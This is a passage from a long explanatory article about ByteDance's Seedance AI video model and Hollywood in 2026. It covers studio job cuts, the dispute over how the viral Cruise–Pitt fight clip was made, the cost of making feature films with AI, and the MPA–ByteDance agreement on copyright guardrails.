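| Technology | $1.4 billion | Merging streaming and computer systems and their teams, AI coding tools |
| Suppliers and contractors | $1.4 billion | Fewer vendors and cheaper contracts |
| Marketing | $1 billion | Combined campaigns and less promotion |

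Skydance has not said how many people it will dismiss. The Los Angeles Times reported on 3 December that the company had told investors it could cut as many as 8,000 jobs, about half of Warner's workforce in the United States and Canada. That number came from one unnamed source. Goldberg (2026), in *Warner Bros. Mood Glum Amid Skydance Layoff Chatter*, writes that Skydance called the report inaccurate but gave no other figure. Several employees told her that the mood at Warner was "grim".

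Even at a generous guess of $200,000 a year per job, cutting 8,000 jobs would save only $1.6 billion, about a quarter of the target. The rest would have to come from offices, software, advertising and suppliers. Suppliers spend much of their income on their own staff, so some of the damage would fall on other companies.

An earlier estimate by the research firm CVL Economics put 4,495 job-years of film and television work in Los Angeles County at risk. A job-year is one full-time job for one year, so a person out of work for three years counts three times. MyNewsLA wrote of "at least 4,500 jobs", probably rounding the same estimate and treating job-years as jobs. The estimate is not directly comparable with the figure of 8,000, which counts jobs across two countries.

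The confirmed cuts are much smaller so far. Dozens of employees have accepted buyouts, including journalists at CNN and CBS News. In November the company laid off at least 25 people from its games division (Manfredi, 2026, *Skydance Games Cuts Staff Amid Reorg One Month After Warner Bros. Merger*). Skydance plans to merge its two largest television studios in January, and larger rounds of layoffs will probably follow early in 2027.

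### What cost Los Angeles 57,000 jobs

Seedance 2.0 can't explain most of the losses, because it arrived in the last of the four years the estimate covers and was at first available only in China. Some illustrators and effects artists may have lost work to earlier AI tools, but the 57,000 figure isn't broken down by cause, so it doesn't show how many.

The Warner merger can't explain most of the job losses either, because it closed only in October 2026 and its largest cuts are still to come. Earlier mergers may have contributed, such as Disney's purchase of 20th Century Fox in 2019 and Skydance's purchase of Paramount in 2025. The case against the Warner deal is still strong, because the company has said openly that it will remove duplicate jobs, which may put thousands of people at Warner out of work in 2027.

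Streaming probably played a part by weakening cable television. When viewers cancel cable, the channels have less money to spend on programmes. Warner reported in mid-2025 that its American pay-TV subscriptions had fallen by 9%, and Netflix did not want Warner's cable channels. Before the Warner deal closed, Paramount was already trying to save $2.7 billion a year, partly by combining its cable and broadcast operations. These figures cover subscribers and savings rather than jobs, so they make the explanation plausible but don't show how large the effect was.

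Production moving away from Los Angeles fits the local figures best, because it removes jobs from the city without reducing the number of films. Other places attract productions with tax credits. Thoelcke mentions a television writer who described American game shows being filmed in Ireland, with contestants flown in from the United States. The settlement with Bonta is stronger evidence, because a state attorney general accepted terms that at first require only that at least a fifth of the merged company's film production take place in the United States. This suggests how much of it already happens elsewhere. The minimum could rise if Congress passes a federal tax credit for filming.

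A studio that films in Dublin instead of Burbank still hires a camera operator, while one that generates the scene on a computer may not need one. Someone in Los Angeles loses work either way, which helps explain why a 15-second clip could seem to confirm a decline that had mostly other causes.

Thoelcke goes further and argues that the merger filings attribute job losses to debt, consolidation and tax advantages abroad, with no mention of AI. He is probably right about the past. But merger filings are poor evidence of AI's effects, since companies write them to satisfy regulators and investors. Thoelcke himself expects film crews to lose jobs to AI, and he quotes Ellison's forecast of "significant efficiencies" from AI across the business.

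His article appeared on 25 September. Six weeks later, Skydance told shareholders that AI would help it save money in administration and programming, but did not say how much. When jobs in those areas are cut, it will often be impossible to tell whether the merger or AI was responsible. If Skydance merges two accounting departments and gives the remaining staff AI tools, it may be able to dismiss more people than either step would allow alone. The company has a reason to cut because of its debt, and AI may let it cut more without losing output.

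Ellison indicated that Skydance's forecasts did not yet include possible savings from AI in filmmaking. The company therefore expects to save its $6 billion even if AI does not make films cheaper to produce. This is the best evidence that Hollywood's most immediate trouble is something other than AI filmmaking, because Ellison is enthusiastic about AI and has good reason to promise investors more from it.

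It is weaker evidence about the longer term, which was Reese's concern. Ellison expects AI to change filmmaking more than computer-generated imagery did in the 1990s, a prediction close to Reese's "revolutionized/decimated". But they differ on what this would mean for the people involved. Ellison says AI "will never be a replacement" for artists and that cheaper production could encourage studios to take more risks on original films.

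Employment would hold up under Ellison's plan only if the number of films grew about as fast as the labour needed for each one shrank. If AI halved the labour in a typical film, Skydance would need to make about 60 films a year to employ as many people as 30 would today, but it has promised 32. The reported settlement terms set a minimum number of films without requiring a minimum number of workers.

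## What the clip did and did not show

In February, the Cruise–Pitt clip seemed to show that making a film would soon take very little labour, which would affect how many people Hollywood employs. Robinson said he had typed two lines to make it, and Reese concluded that one person at a computer would soon be able to match a studio release. That conclusion assumes that the two lines really produced the scene, that the scene was about as good as a filmed one, and that making a feature film is mostly a matter of repeating the process. A week after Robinson's post, a software developer challenged the first assumption.

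### Peterson's green-screen footage

Aron Peterson, who has worked in film production and visual effects, published his challenge on 18 February on his website, Shokunin Studio. He wrote that he had needed only ten seconds on Seedance's own site to find footage of two stuntmen performing the same fight in front of a green screen. The site had used the footage to demonstrate an anime-style fight. Kotaku reported that Peterson posted a comparison of the two videos on YouTube.

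He concluded that Robinson's clip came from a "bog standard video to video workflow" that combined the stuntmen's movements with faces from photographs of Cruise and Pitt. He thought someone had filmed the stuntmen from several angles, generated a clip for each angle and joined the clips together. He asked Robinson and Seedance whether the input had really been two lines, or "2 lines, green screen video footage, and face references too".

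Neither seems to have answered. Kotaku, The A.V. Club's *Great job, Internet!* and Redmond (2026), in *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham*, covered the challenge but included no reply. Robinson did respond to general criticism of the clip. *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement* quotes him asking, "should I be killed for typing two lines and pressing a button?" In that quote, he repeats the claim about the text but doesn't say whether he also uploaded anything.

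The A.V. Club could not find the green-screen footage on Seedance's site. Several links there were broken, and the magazine thought the reference videos might be behind a paywall. The claim about where the footage came from therefore rests on Peterson's word, though anyone could judge the resemblance from his comparison.

### Two ways to make a fight scene

In text-to-video, the user types a description and the model generates a video, filling in whatever the description leaves out. A two-line description of Cruise fighting Pitt in a ruined city leaves out nearly every detail, including who throws the first punch and where the camera is placed. The user can keep the result or change the wording and try again.

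With a reference video, the work starts before the user prompts the model. Someone designs the fight, performers rehearse it, and a camera operator films them. The user then uploads the footage for the model to follow, adds pictures of the people who should appear in the new video, and writes a prompt explaining what each file is for. In a sample prompt from ByteDance's launch announcement, the character comes from one image, the scene from a second and the props from a third.

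| Part of the scene | Typed prompt only | Reference video and photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves of the fight | Model invents them | Choreographer and performers |
| Camera angles and movement | Model, guided by the prompt | Camera operator |
| Faces | Model, from a name or description | Photographs |
| Setting and light | Model, guided by the prompt | Model, guided by the prompt or an image |
| Choice of the final take | User | User |

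The second method needs no location or stars and much less effects work, but it still needs a fight team. If Peterson is right, the clip is poor evidence that AI can replace stunt performers, and better evidence that it can replace the artists who would otherwise put a star's face on a stunt double. SAG-AFTRA has as much to object to whichever method Robinson used, because the clip still shows Cruise's and Pitt's faces.

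### What the match establishes

If the two fights match move for move, coincidence is very unlikely. A model working from a two-line prompt would have had to reproduce dozens of the stunt choreographer's choices about fists, feet and timing by chance. The model may have been trained on the footage and reproduced it, or someone may have made the green-screen version from Robinson's clip during the following week. Peterson's explanation is simpler than either, since it only requires Robinson to have used one of Seedance's advertised features.

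Robinson's other posts also fit this explanation. On 12 February, ARY News' *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026) reported that he had shared several versions of the scene, with different dialogue, character details and camera angles but the same core choreography. Entering the same two-line prompt again would normally produce a different fight, whereas a reference video keeps the moves the same. But he could have used his first clip as the reference for the others, so the variations don't show how he made the first one.

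Peterson's remaining arguments are weaker. He took the camera movement as a sign of real footage, because AI models are bad at imitating a handheld camera. That had been a reasonable rule, but the technical report *Seedance 2.0* lists handheld effects in game-style shots among the model's new abilities. He also noticed that the punches miss, as they do when stuntmen avoid hurting each other, but a model that learned fighting from films would have learned from punches that miss. Seedance 2.0 can also put several shots into one 15-second clip, so nobody needed to generate a separate clip for each angle.

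ByteDance's test results suggest that Robinson might have used Seedance 2.0's video editing feature. When editing an existing video, the model scored 3.79 out of 5 for following the reference material and 3.75 for leaving the rest intact. When it had to copy movement from a reference video into a new scene, it scored only 2.64 for how closely it followed the reference. A close match would therefore be easier to get by replacing the two men in the footage than by asking for a new fight based on it.

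The match doesn't show who supplied the footage. Robinson may have filmed it, received it from ByteDance or taken it from the site. His statement about the prompt could be literally true, since an instruction to replace two men in a video with two men in photographs takes about two lines. It would still have misled his readers, who thought the two lines were all the work involved.

Peterson's discovery also concerns only one clip, not the limits of the model. ByteDance's announcement includes a sword fight in a bamboo forest that it labels as text-to-video. The prompt is considerably longer than two lines, at more than 100 words, and specifies the camera movements, the slow motion and the moment when a hat splits open. ByteDance chose the example, so it shows the model at its best, but it does suggest that Seedance could produce a convincing fight without stuntmen.

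### Who corrected the story

Some outlets, including Deseret News, attributed the two-line prompt to Robinson from the start, so their wording needed no correction. Others reported it as fact. *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt*, in International Business Times UK, said, "Two lines of text. That is all it took." In June, the summary under the South China Morning Post's headline still said that the clip "was generated with a two-line prompt", and Sharma's article in Variety India said much the same in July.

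No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* had told its readers, many of them filmmakers, that the clip was not a matter of "pasting faces onto stuntmen", and that line was also still there in June. It is right in a narrow sense, because Seedance generates new images rather than pasting faces onto old ones. But it discourages readers from considering the possibility that stuntmen were involved at all.

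The A.V. Club did publish a follow-up, but it had less to correct because it had suspected from the beginning that the clip was a digital makeover of a human fight. Some of the sceptics then claimed more than Peterson had shown. The television writer David Slack called the clip "a con", and Redmond wrote that Seedance had "faked the results". This treats a video that Robinson posted as something the company did, a mistake Breitbart had made from the opposite side. Peterson also assumed that the clip was marketing, but the matching choreography is not evidence of that.

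### From 15 seconds to 100 minutes

Even if Robinson's claim was entirely true, a 100-minute film would need 400 clips of 15 seconds or 200 clips of 30 seconds, and more if the filmmaker discarded any footage.

ByteDance's test results allow a rough estimate of how many attempts were rejected. Its raters gave each text-to-video clip up to six scores, covering motion, appearance, sound and how well the clip followed the prompt. A score of 3 counted as usable and 4 as satisfactory. The technical report gives the pass rate for each quality, but not the share of clips that passed on all of them. That share can't be higher than the lowest single pass rate. If a clip's failures on different qualities were unrelated, the share would equal the six rates multiplied together. The true figure probably lies between the two, since a clip that is bad in one way is often bad in others.

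| Standard on all six qualities | Share of clips that pass | Attempts needed for 400 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Usable (3 or more) | 59% to 84% | About 480 to 680 |
| Satisfactory (4 or more) | 5% to 51% | About 780 to 7,700 |

People who do this work expect to reject more clips than the top row implies. Young, who has worked in post-production for over two decades, expected to need at least three or four prompts for each usable clip, which would mean 1,200 to 1,600 attempts for a feature film. He also mentioned Coca-Cola's AI-generated Christmas advertisement, whose makers generated roughly 70,000 clips, though they had to use models older than Seedance 2.0.

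Even 7,700 attempts, the highest figure in the table, would be feasible for a determined filmmaker. At the spring price of $4.50 for 15 seconds, they would cost about $35,000, and watching them all once would take 32 hours. If generating enough good clips were the only problem, Reese's lone filmmaker could already have managed it.

### Why the clips have to match

The harder problem is that the 400 clips must look like parts of one film. A filmmaker can judge a clip's quality by watching it, and can replace a bad one without touching the others, but its consistency depends on the rest of the film. A beautiful shot is unusable if the heroine's jacket has changed colour since the previous one, or if the door she came through has moved across the room. Even if the model got her face right in 99% of the clips, about four of the 400 would show someone slightly different.

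A short prompt makes this worse, because the model fills in whatever the text omits and may do so differently each time. Filmmakers therefore choose pictures of each character and place and give the model the same ones for every shot. This also reduces checking, since comparing each of 400 clips with a fixed set of pictures takes 400 checks, while comparing the clips with one another would take 79,800.

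The Cruise–Pitt clip avoided most of this difficulty. It was 15 seconds long, so it had no earlier scene to match. Cruise and Pitt also have some of the most photographed faces in the world, and a user can ask for them by name if the model allows it. An original character has no established appearance for the model to draw on.

ByteDance acknowledged problems of this kind in February and April. It wanted to improve consistency when several people appear together, text accuracy and complicated edits. When the model continued an existing video, colours could shift and people could disappear or appear twice. The model's weakest reference task was extending a clip, where 32% of results got full marks for following the user's instructions. The figure for Google's Veo 3.1 was 89%, although it could extend only videos it had generated itself.

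### The Verge's review and later models

In a review for The Verge on 24 February, *Seedance 2.0 might be gen AI video's next big hope*, Pulliam-Moore (2026) agreed that Robinson's clips looked much better than most AI video. He wrote that the characters moved with a fluidity "almost passing for choreography", apparently unaware that the movement might have been choreographed. The actor Simu Liu, who played Marvel's martial arts hero Shang-Chi, had found the fight terrible. If Peterson is right, Liu's criticism applied partly to the stuntmen's performance.

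Pulliam-Moore still called the results "slop", more because they came from a process without direct artistic intent than because they looked bad. He also thought the model's main achievement was making polished copies of other people's work, and that it could do this because ByteDance had trained it on data the company had no right to use.

His best example was a short film that the director Jia Zhangke made with Seedance 2.0, in which Jia argues about creativity with an AI copy of himself. Pulliam-Moore found it smooth and coherent, but saw people in the background flicker in and out of view. The shots were very short, and the editing made them feel like parts of longer takes. He concluded that skilled filmmakers could make "passable things" by working around the model's faults. This seems inconsistent with his definition of slop, because a director who hides a model's mistakes through editing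 is exercising artistic intent.

Some of the technical limits have since gone. By July Adobe was offering Seedance 2.0 at up to 4K resolution, well above the original 720p. On 31 July ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) announced Seedance 2.5, which makes 30-second clips, accepts up to 30 reference images and can extend a video to several minutes while keeping its characters and setting. These features, as the company describes them, address the short shots and poor continuity that Pulliam-Moore noticed, but not his objection to the training data.

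Longer clips still require the preparation. In November the AI software company Krea (2026) described how it made *ROCKET*, a short film about a girl who builds a rocket, with Seedance 2.5. Before making any shots, the team listed every character, important prop and location in the script and generated an image for each, including front, back and close-up views of the characters. Krea sells these tools and would benefit from making the process sound effortless.

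The Chinese technology site ifanr gave a more detailed account in September, after two of its staff made a six-minute film based on *Dune* with the same model. According to *用 Seedance 2.5 拍《沙丘 3》，我们替你把 AI 短片的坑全都踩过了* (2026; roughly, "We shot *Dune 3* with Seedance 2.5 and made all the mistakes for you"), the work took 12 days and used more than 3,000 yuan (over $400) of credits. The pair spent a day on the script and three on pictures of characters, costumes and places. The video platform's copyright check rejected designs based on stills from the films, so they removed recognisable details such as the desert people's blue eyes.

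For each 30-second clip, the two wrote a timeline of where the characters stood, what they did and how the camera moved. Where the timeline was vague, characters swapped places or acted out of order. The two then generated shots repeatedly, chose the best and edited them. According to the article, a single prompt did not produce the film.

At that rate, a 100-minute film would take the same two people about 200 days and cost some 50,000 yuan in credits, or around $7,000. This estimate is crude, because a long film is harder to keep consistent than a short one, and quality that impresses an audience for six minutes may not hold its attention for 100. But this was their first attempt, and they could reuse many of the pictures in later scenes. Feature-length work is at least possible, as the 95-minute *Hell Grind* had shown by the time of Cannes. Two hundred days is far more work than Robinson's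 post implied, but two people is still a tiny crew for a feature film. So Reese could be right about how few people a film will need, even if stuntmen performed the fight that frightened him.

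## Whether ByteDance became Hollywood's opponent or its supplier

By the summer of 2026, American directors were planning feature films with Seedance, and ByteDance was holding parties to attract more of them. Readers of the February coverage had little reason to expect this. A foreign company had apparently attacked an industry, and the industry had threatened to sue.

### A short pause

ByteDance reportedly suspended the release of Seedance 2.0 outside China at first. IIPLA's *ByteDance and Hollywood's MPA forge agreement to safeguard intellectual property* presents the suspension as part of the company's effort to satisfy the studios. But in the March letter that Blackburn's office published, Senators Blackburn and Welch called the promised safeguards "a delay tactic" and made a shutdown the condition for lasting economic ties with democratic countries.

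ByteDance instead ended the pause within a few months and brought Seedance to the United States that spring. It added the model to CapCut and introduced it at an event in Santa Monica, a few miles from several of the studios that had written to the company.

Netflix threatened "immediate litigation" in February, but by December neither it nor any other major studio appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance. The lawsuits that went ahead involved other plaintiffs, such as the YouTube creators, or other defendants, such as MiniMax and Midjourney.

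### Cannes

In May, ByteDance took Seedance to the Cannes film festival, where it threw what the Los Angeles Times called a lavish caviar party. Chinese state media counted eight Seedance films there. That may sound more impressive than it was, because companies can rent screening rooms at the Cannes film market and show films that the festival didn't select.

In August the Chinese technology site TMTPost reported in *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* (roughly, "Behind the Seedance craze hides a $5 billion unicorn") that Higgsfield, the American company behind the 95-minute *Hell Grind*, has about 150 employees and makes no video models itself. It sells access to other companies' models, including Seedance, Google's Veo and Kuaishou's Kling. It was already advertising seven days of unlimited use to anyone who subscribed before Seedance 2.5 arrived.

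*Hell Grind* therefore advertised both ByteDance and Higgsfield. ByteDance could show that its model was good enough for a feature-length film, and Higgsfield could show its customers what they might make with a subscription. The film is good evidence that an American company wanted to sell Seedance, but weaker evidence about Hollywood, because Higgsfield is a software reseller and not a studio.

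TMTPost described a shift from foreign models coming to China to Chinese models going abroad. This is a commercial version of the soft-power argument, but Higgsfield can send its customers to Google's model whenever they prefer it.

### Who was using it by July

The fullest account of ByteDance's American campaign is the Los Angeles Times story that the Miami Herald ran in July under its "China-backed" headline. The article does not name the group linked to the Chinese government that hosted the Santa Monica launch, or explain the link. It mostly describes ordinary sales work. ByteDance had begun hiring for 100 roles, signed several independent filmmakers and privately discussed financing AI films. The company declined to comment on its expansion.

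ByteDance also held panels in May at AI on the Lot, an event in Culver City that the article calls Amazon's. Amazon's film business is a member of the MPA, which had sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter three months earlier. The people who run Amazon's events may not agree with the people who protect its films, but ByteDance could still promote Seedance at an MPA member's event while the dispute was unresolved.

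The filmmakers in the article are mostly independents. Rupert Wainwright wanted to use Seedance for *Sebastian*, a film about a Christian saint in third-century Rome, which he planned to shoot partly on location in Europe. Steven Schneider, the producer of *Paranormal Activity*, had announced a horror film called *Terrarium*. Its director, Jason Zada, said Seedance would generate all of it, but he also planned to film union actors on a soundstage first and decide later which parts to generate. Aron Peterson thinks the Cruise–Pitt clip also started with people performing in front of a camera.

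Kavan Cardoza is closer to Rhett Reese's lone filmmaker. He makes a fantasy series, *The Chronicle of Bones*, by himself. Every month he releases an episode of up to 30 minutes on YouTube, and the episodes average three million views. For one character, he photographed himself in a three-faced mask and a tattered jacket, turned the pictures into a stylised person and gave them to Seedance as references. Cardoza said he had become completely dependent on the model because it kept his characters consistent between shots. But even he wants to join Hollywood more than replace it, and he hopes a major studio will turn his series into a film.

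ByteDance gives filmmakers like these free monthly credits and early access to new features, and in return they test its models and help make the company better known. Their enthusiasm may be sincere, but it is also part of what ByteDance gets in exchange. The article does not say which of the people it quotes received credits.

It also describes Chinese companies as undercutting their American rivals, citing $9 a minute for Seedance against $24 for Google's Veo. At that rate, 15 seconds would cost $2.25, less than half the $5 that Zada estimated for 15 seconds in high definition. The comparison omits cheaper American models, such as xAI's. Seedance's price advantage over Veo helps explain why an independent filmmaker might choose it, but a studio would have other concerns.

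### What the studios say and what they may do

The evidence that major studios use Seedance is second-hand. Joel Kuwahara, an animation producer who worked on early seasons of *The Simpsons*, told the Los Angeles Times that many studios had not approved the tool but were allowing people to use it "with a wink and a nod". He did not name any studio or production.

His account is plausible, since studios hire many outside companies and can't easily tell which software an artist used for a storyboard or a background. A studio that had accused ByteDance of building Seedance from stolen films would also have good reason to keep quiet about using it, since admitting this would be embarrassing and might help ByteDance's lawyers.

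More specifically, Zada said that ByteDance had quoted some major studios $2 million for unrestricted special access to Seedance. The quote doesn't show that any studio bought access, and Zada depends on the model for his own film. If the quote is real, it is an odd price for video alone, because $2 million would buy about 1,850 hours at the spring rate of $0.30 per second.

"Unrestricted" access may be valuable because a filter that stops strangers from generating Spider-Man also stops Sony's own artists, unless ByteDance makes an exception for them. ByteDance could then charge the owner of a character for access it had blocked at the owner's request. This is only one possible explanation, since it is unclear from the article which restrictions the fee would remove.

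Amit Jain, head of the American video company Luma, said the big studios might use Chinese models for early design work, but the political and legal risks were too great for finished films. "Can you imagine Disney using the ByteDance model for the next 'Snow White'?" he asked. Jain sells a competing product to the same studios, so he has a reason to say this, but Disney's lawyers would probably agree with him.

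Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, an executive at JioStar, Disney's joint venture with India's Reliance Industries, was more impressed. He said Seedance had made possible a kind of "spectacle filmmaking" that other models didn't deliver as well. He did not say that JioStar used it.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *A Once Wary Hollywood Slowly Warms to AI* (2026) reported in July that Hollywood was forming partnerships with AI start-ups and using AI more openly in productions. The article traced the change to early March and to Netflix, which had threatened to sue ByteDance about two weeks before. Netflix had objected in February to unlicensed copies of its shows, which is consistent with using AI itself.

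### Seedance 2.5 and the August study

ByteDance Seed announced Seedance 2.5 on 31 July as a tool for "professional, complex fields like film and advertising". Users can change one moment in a clip without remaking the rest. They can also upload green-screen footage, or a plain grey 3D model of a scene, to guide the finished images. TMTPost's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* (roughly, "Seedance 2.5 is here: can ByteDance beat itself?") mentions plug-ins for Maya and Blender, which animators already use. Its testers found the results longer and steadier than before, but still weak on details.

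These features, including the Maya plug-in, are meant for people who already work in film rather than amateurs writing two-line prompts. By 20 August ByteDance was also testing Seedance Studio, a service that covers filmmaking from planning to the finished film, according to TMTPost's *Seedance 2.5来了，但行业真的准备好了吗？* ("Seedance 2.5 is here, but is the industry really ready?").

In August, Deadline reported research in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to copy Hollywood's intellectual property. WorldPing's brief summary of the story, *After Chaos Of Cruise Vs Pitt AI Deepfakes*, does not name the researchers or give the number of prompts they tried. The Russian site PlayGround.ru also covered the study in *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* ("Seedance 2.5 has begun blocking the creation of Cruise and Pitt deepfakes"), which concludes that ByteDance seemed to have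 kept its promise.

The strength of a claim like this depends on how many prompts were tried. If researchers tried 100 and the model refused them all, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. That would be a great improvement on February, but if users made a million such attempts, as many as 30,000 could succeed.

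Test results also depend on how the tester tries to produce an actor's likeness. The simplest filter checks the prompt for names, so a user can avoid it by describing a famous actor without naming him. Other filters compare uploaded pictures with known faces or check the finished video before the user sees it. If Peterson is right about how Robinson made the Cruise–Pitt clip, a test of typed names alone would not cover that method, and a thorough test would also include photographs and reference videos.

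SuperCLUE's October results and ifanr's work on its *Dune* film also suggest that the filters had become stricter, although ifanr's staff got their designs past the copyright check with only small changes.

### The agreement of 17 August

The MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on 17 August, just under six months after the MPA's cease-and-desist letter. Such a memorandum states what the parties intend to do and, unlike a contract, is often not binding. Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026) describes this one as a "shared framework to maintain strong guardrails" on models such as Seedance and the image generator Seedream.

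John Rogovin, the former Warner lawyer who had received the studios' letters, said in ByteDance's statement that the company would continue to strengthen its safeguards. The MPA credited ByteDance with progress and said it would keep working with the company to improve them. Charles Rivkin, who had demanded in February that ByteDance stop at once, now praised months of "constructive engagement".

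According to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026), the MPA says that ByteDance took its feedback and put new guardrails in place. Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, noted that the MPA and ByteDance did not readily share details of how the safeguards work. The MPA's statement is useful evidence because it would have had every reason to complain if Seedance were still producing Darth Vader on request, but it also wanted a success to show its members.

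The announcement does not mention past training, which was half of the original complaint. According to Sunil (2026), in *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools*, the MPA's February letter alleged that ByteDance had trained Seedance 2.0 on copyrighted works and generated unauthorised videos of SpongeBob and a scene from *Stranger Things*. Filters can stop a model from showing what it has learned, but they don't remove it from the model or provide payment for it. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* made this its main criticism and called the agreement "a truce, not a settlement". It noted that the pact is not a licence, so the studios are apparently not being paid.

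The agreement covers models offered through TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina, among other services, as MLex's *ByteDance, US MPA agree AI safeguards to protect film, TV intellectual property* (2026) also reported. The joint venture is notable because it is an American-controlled company, with Oracle among its investors, that now offers ByteDance's models to its users.

The list does not include outside companies such as Higgsfield and Adobe, although "among others" may be meant to cover them. ByteDance could technically require the same filters for these companies' customers, because Seedance is not available for download and their requests have to go to a hosted copy of the model. Whether it does so matters because many filmmakers use the model through these companies rather than TikTok.

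Actors get less from the agreement than studios do. In February, ByteDance promised to prevent the unauthorised use of "intellectual property and likeness", but the August announcement mentions only intellectual property. Lawyers sometimes use that term to include a performer's right to control the use of their face, so the wording doesn't exclude likeness, though both sides mainly discuss film and television content.

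SAG-AFTRA, which had sided with the studios in February, was not a party to the agreement. Neither Sunil nor The Next Web quotes the union on the deal. If ByteDance weakened its rules on real people's faces but kept blocking Spider-Man, Cruise and Pitt would have more reason to object than the MPA.

ByteDance and the MPA announced no outside audit, deadline or penalty. The Next Web warned that ByteDance could quietly loosen safeguards that outsiders can't inspect, and that enforcing them across its enormous apps would be hard. The studios' main means of enforcement is still a lawsuit, as it was in February. American copyright law generally gives owners three years to sue, and neither side has announced that the studios gave up that right, so they could still sue over the February clips, probably until early 2029. Praising ByteDance's progress would, however, make a harshly worded complaint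 less convincing.

Some reports presented even the agreement as a story about a country, as Business Standard did with its headline about "China's ByteDance", while others presented it as a story about the fight scene. A line below the headline of Knapp's article says the MPA had sent its letter over the fake fight between Cruise and Pitt. But the passages that Axios and Sunil quoted from the letter are about the studios' intellectual property, so the agreement addresses the studios' complaint and only indirectly the problem raised by the clip.

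### Use after the agreement

The agreement removed one obstacle to Hollywood's use of Seedance, but there is little sign that the major studios changed their policies in the following months. The clearest public examples of work with Seedance 2.5 that autumn, ifanr's *Dune* film and Krea's *ROCKET*, came from outside Hollywood. By December, major studios' use of Seedance was still mostly tacit, with what Kuwahara called a "wink and a nod".

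That silence could mean that the studios consider the model too risky for finished work, as Jain believes, or that they are using it secretly. A film can also take more than a year to reach cinemas, so productions that began using Seedance after August might not appear until late 2027. Independent films such as *Terrarium* will probably provide evidence sooner.

### Pressure or a way into the market

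One explanation for the truce is that the pressure worked. In February, users could generate videos of Spider-Man and Tom Cruise. After the letters, ByteDance delayed its foreign release, added blocks in CapCut and launched a new model that, according to the August study, refused such requests. The MPA got these changes without a lawsuit, while its members were still arguing with Midjourney about training data more than a year after suing it.

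The other explanation is that ByteDance used the dispute to enter the American market. *Seedance 2.0 and the New AI Hollywood Playbook*, a marsmag article, calls this approach "Launch First, Negotiate Later" in its subtitle. ByteDance released a tool with few restrictions and got worldwide publicity. It then gave up the feature that caused the most trouble, but kept the model and paid no announced fee. By August, the trade body that had denounced it was vouching for its progress.

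Both explanations can be true, because a cautious customer would also want safeguards. They differ on why ByteDance added the safeguards, and so on what it is likely to do when nobody is pressuring it.

| Matter | If pressure was the main cause | If market entry was the main aim | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in America | ByteDance waits until the dispute is settled | ByteDance starts selling as soon as it can | Launch and hiring came months before the agreement |
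| New models | Filters are in place from the first day | Filters are as strict as important customers require | Seedance 2.5 had filters, but came out during the talks |
| Users in China | Filters may be weaker, since Hollywood has less influence there | The same | ByteDance Seed launched the model there first; ifanr met a copyright check |
| Studio characters | Blocked for everyone without permission | Available to owners who pay | Zada's report of $2 million quotes |
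| Past training | Studios keep pressing for payment | Studios drop the matter in return for access | No payment announced |

The timing of the American launch is the best evidence for the second explanation. ByteDance was courting filmmakers in Santa Monica, Cannes and Culver City well before the MPA gave its approval. A company frightened by the letters might have waited. But ByteDance could have ignored the letters altogether, and it had a commercial reason to keep the weaker safeguards, since the model had become famous through clips of well-known characters.

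The filters' behaviour in China doesn't fit either explanation well. Neither the MPA nor a Hollywood customer would gain much from stopping two journalists in China who wanted to make a *Dune* film. ByteDance may find it easier to use one set of filters everywhere, or it may worry about Chinese courts, which have already held an AI service liable for copying Ultraman. So some of the improvement might have happened without Hollywood.

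ByteDance said the February clips came from a limited test before the official launch. If it had already planned to add safeguards for the full release, the letters changed less than the MPA suggests. The delay abroad is harder to explain without the complaints, because ByteDance had little other reason to postpone a finished and widely praised product. Pressure from the studios probably led ByteDance to add stricter safeguards sooner, even if it would have added some of them anyway.

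ByteDance's next major model will be a better test. The company launched Seedance 2.5 17 days before announcing the agreement, when a wave of Spider-Man clips could have ruined the talks. If the next model also blocks studio characters during its first limited test, that would suggest a lasting change. If the clips return and ByteDance again promises to do better after receiving letters, marsmag's description will look right.

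ByteDance could also become a Hollywood supplier and then be replaced. By November, Google's cheaper model was ahead of Seedance in Arena's rankings. Zada, whose film depends on Seedance more than most, had already told the Los Angeles Times how filmmakers choose a model: "We're not loyal. Whatever is the best, we're going to use it."
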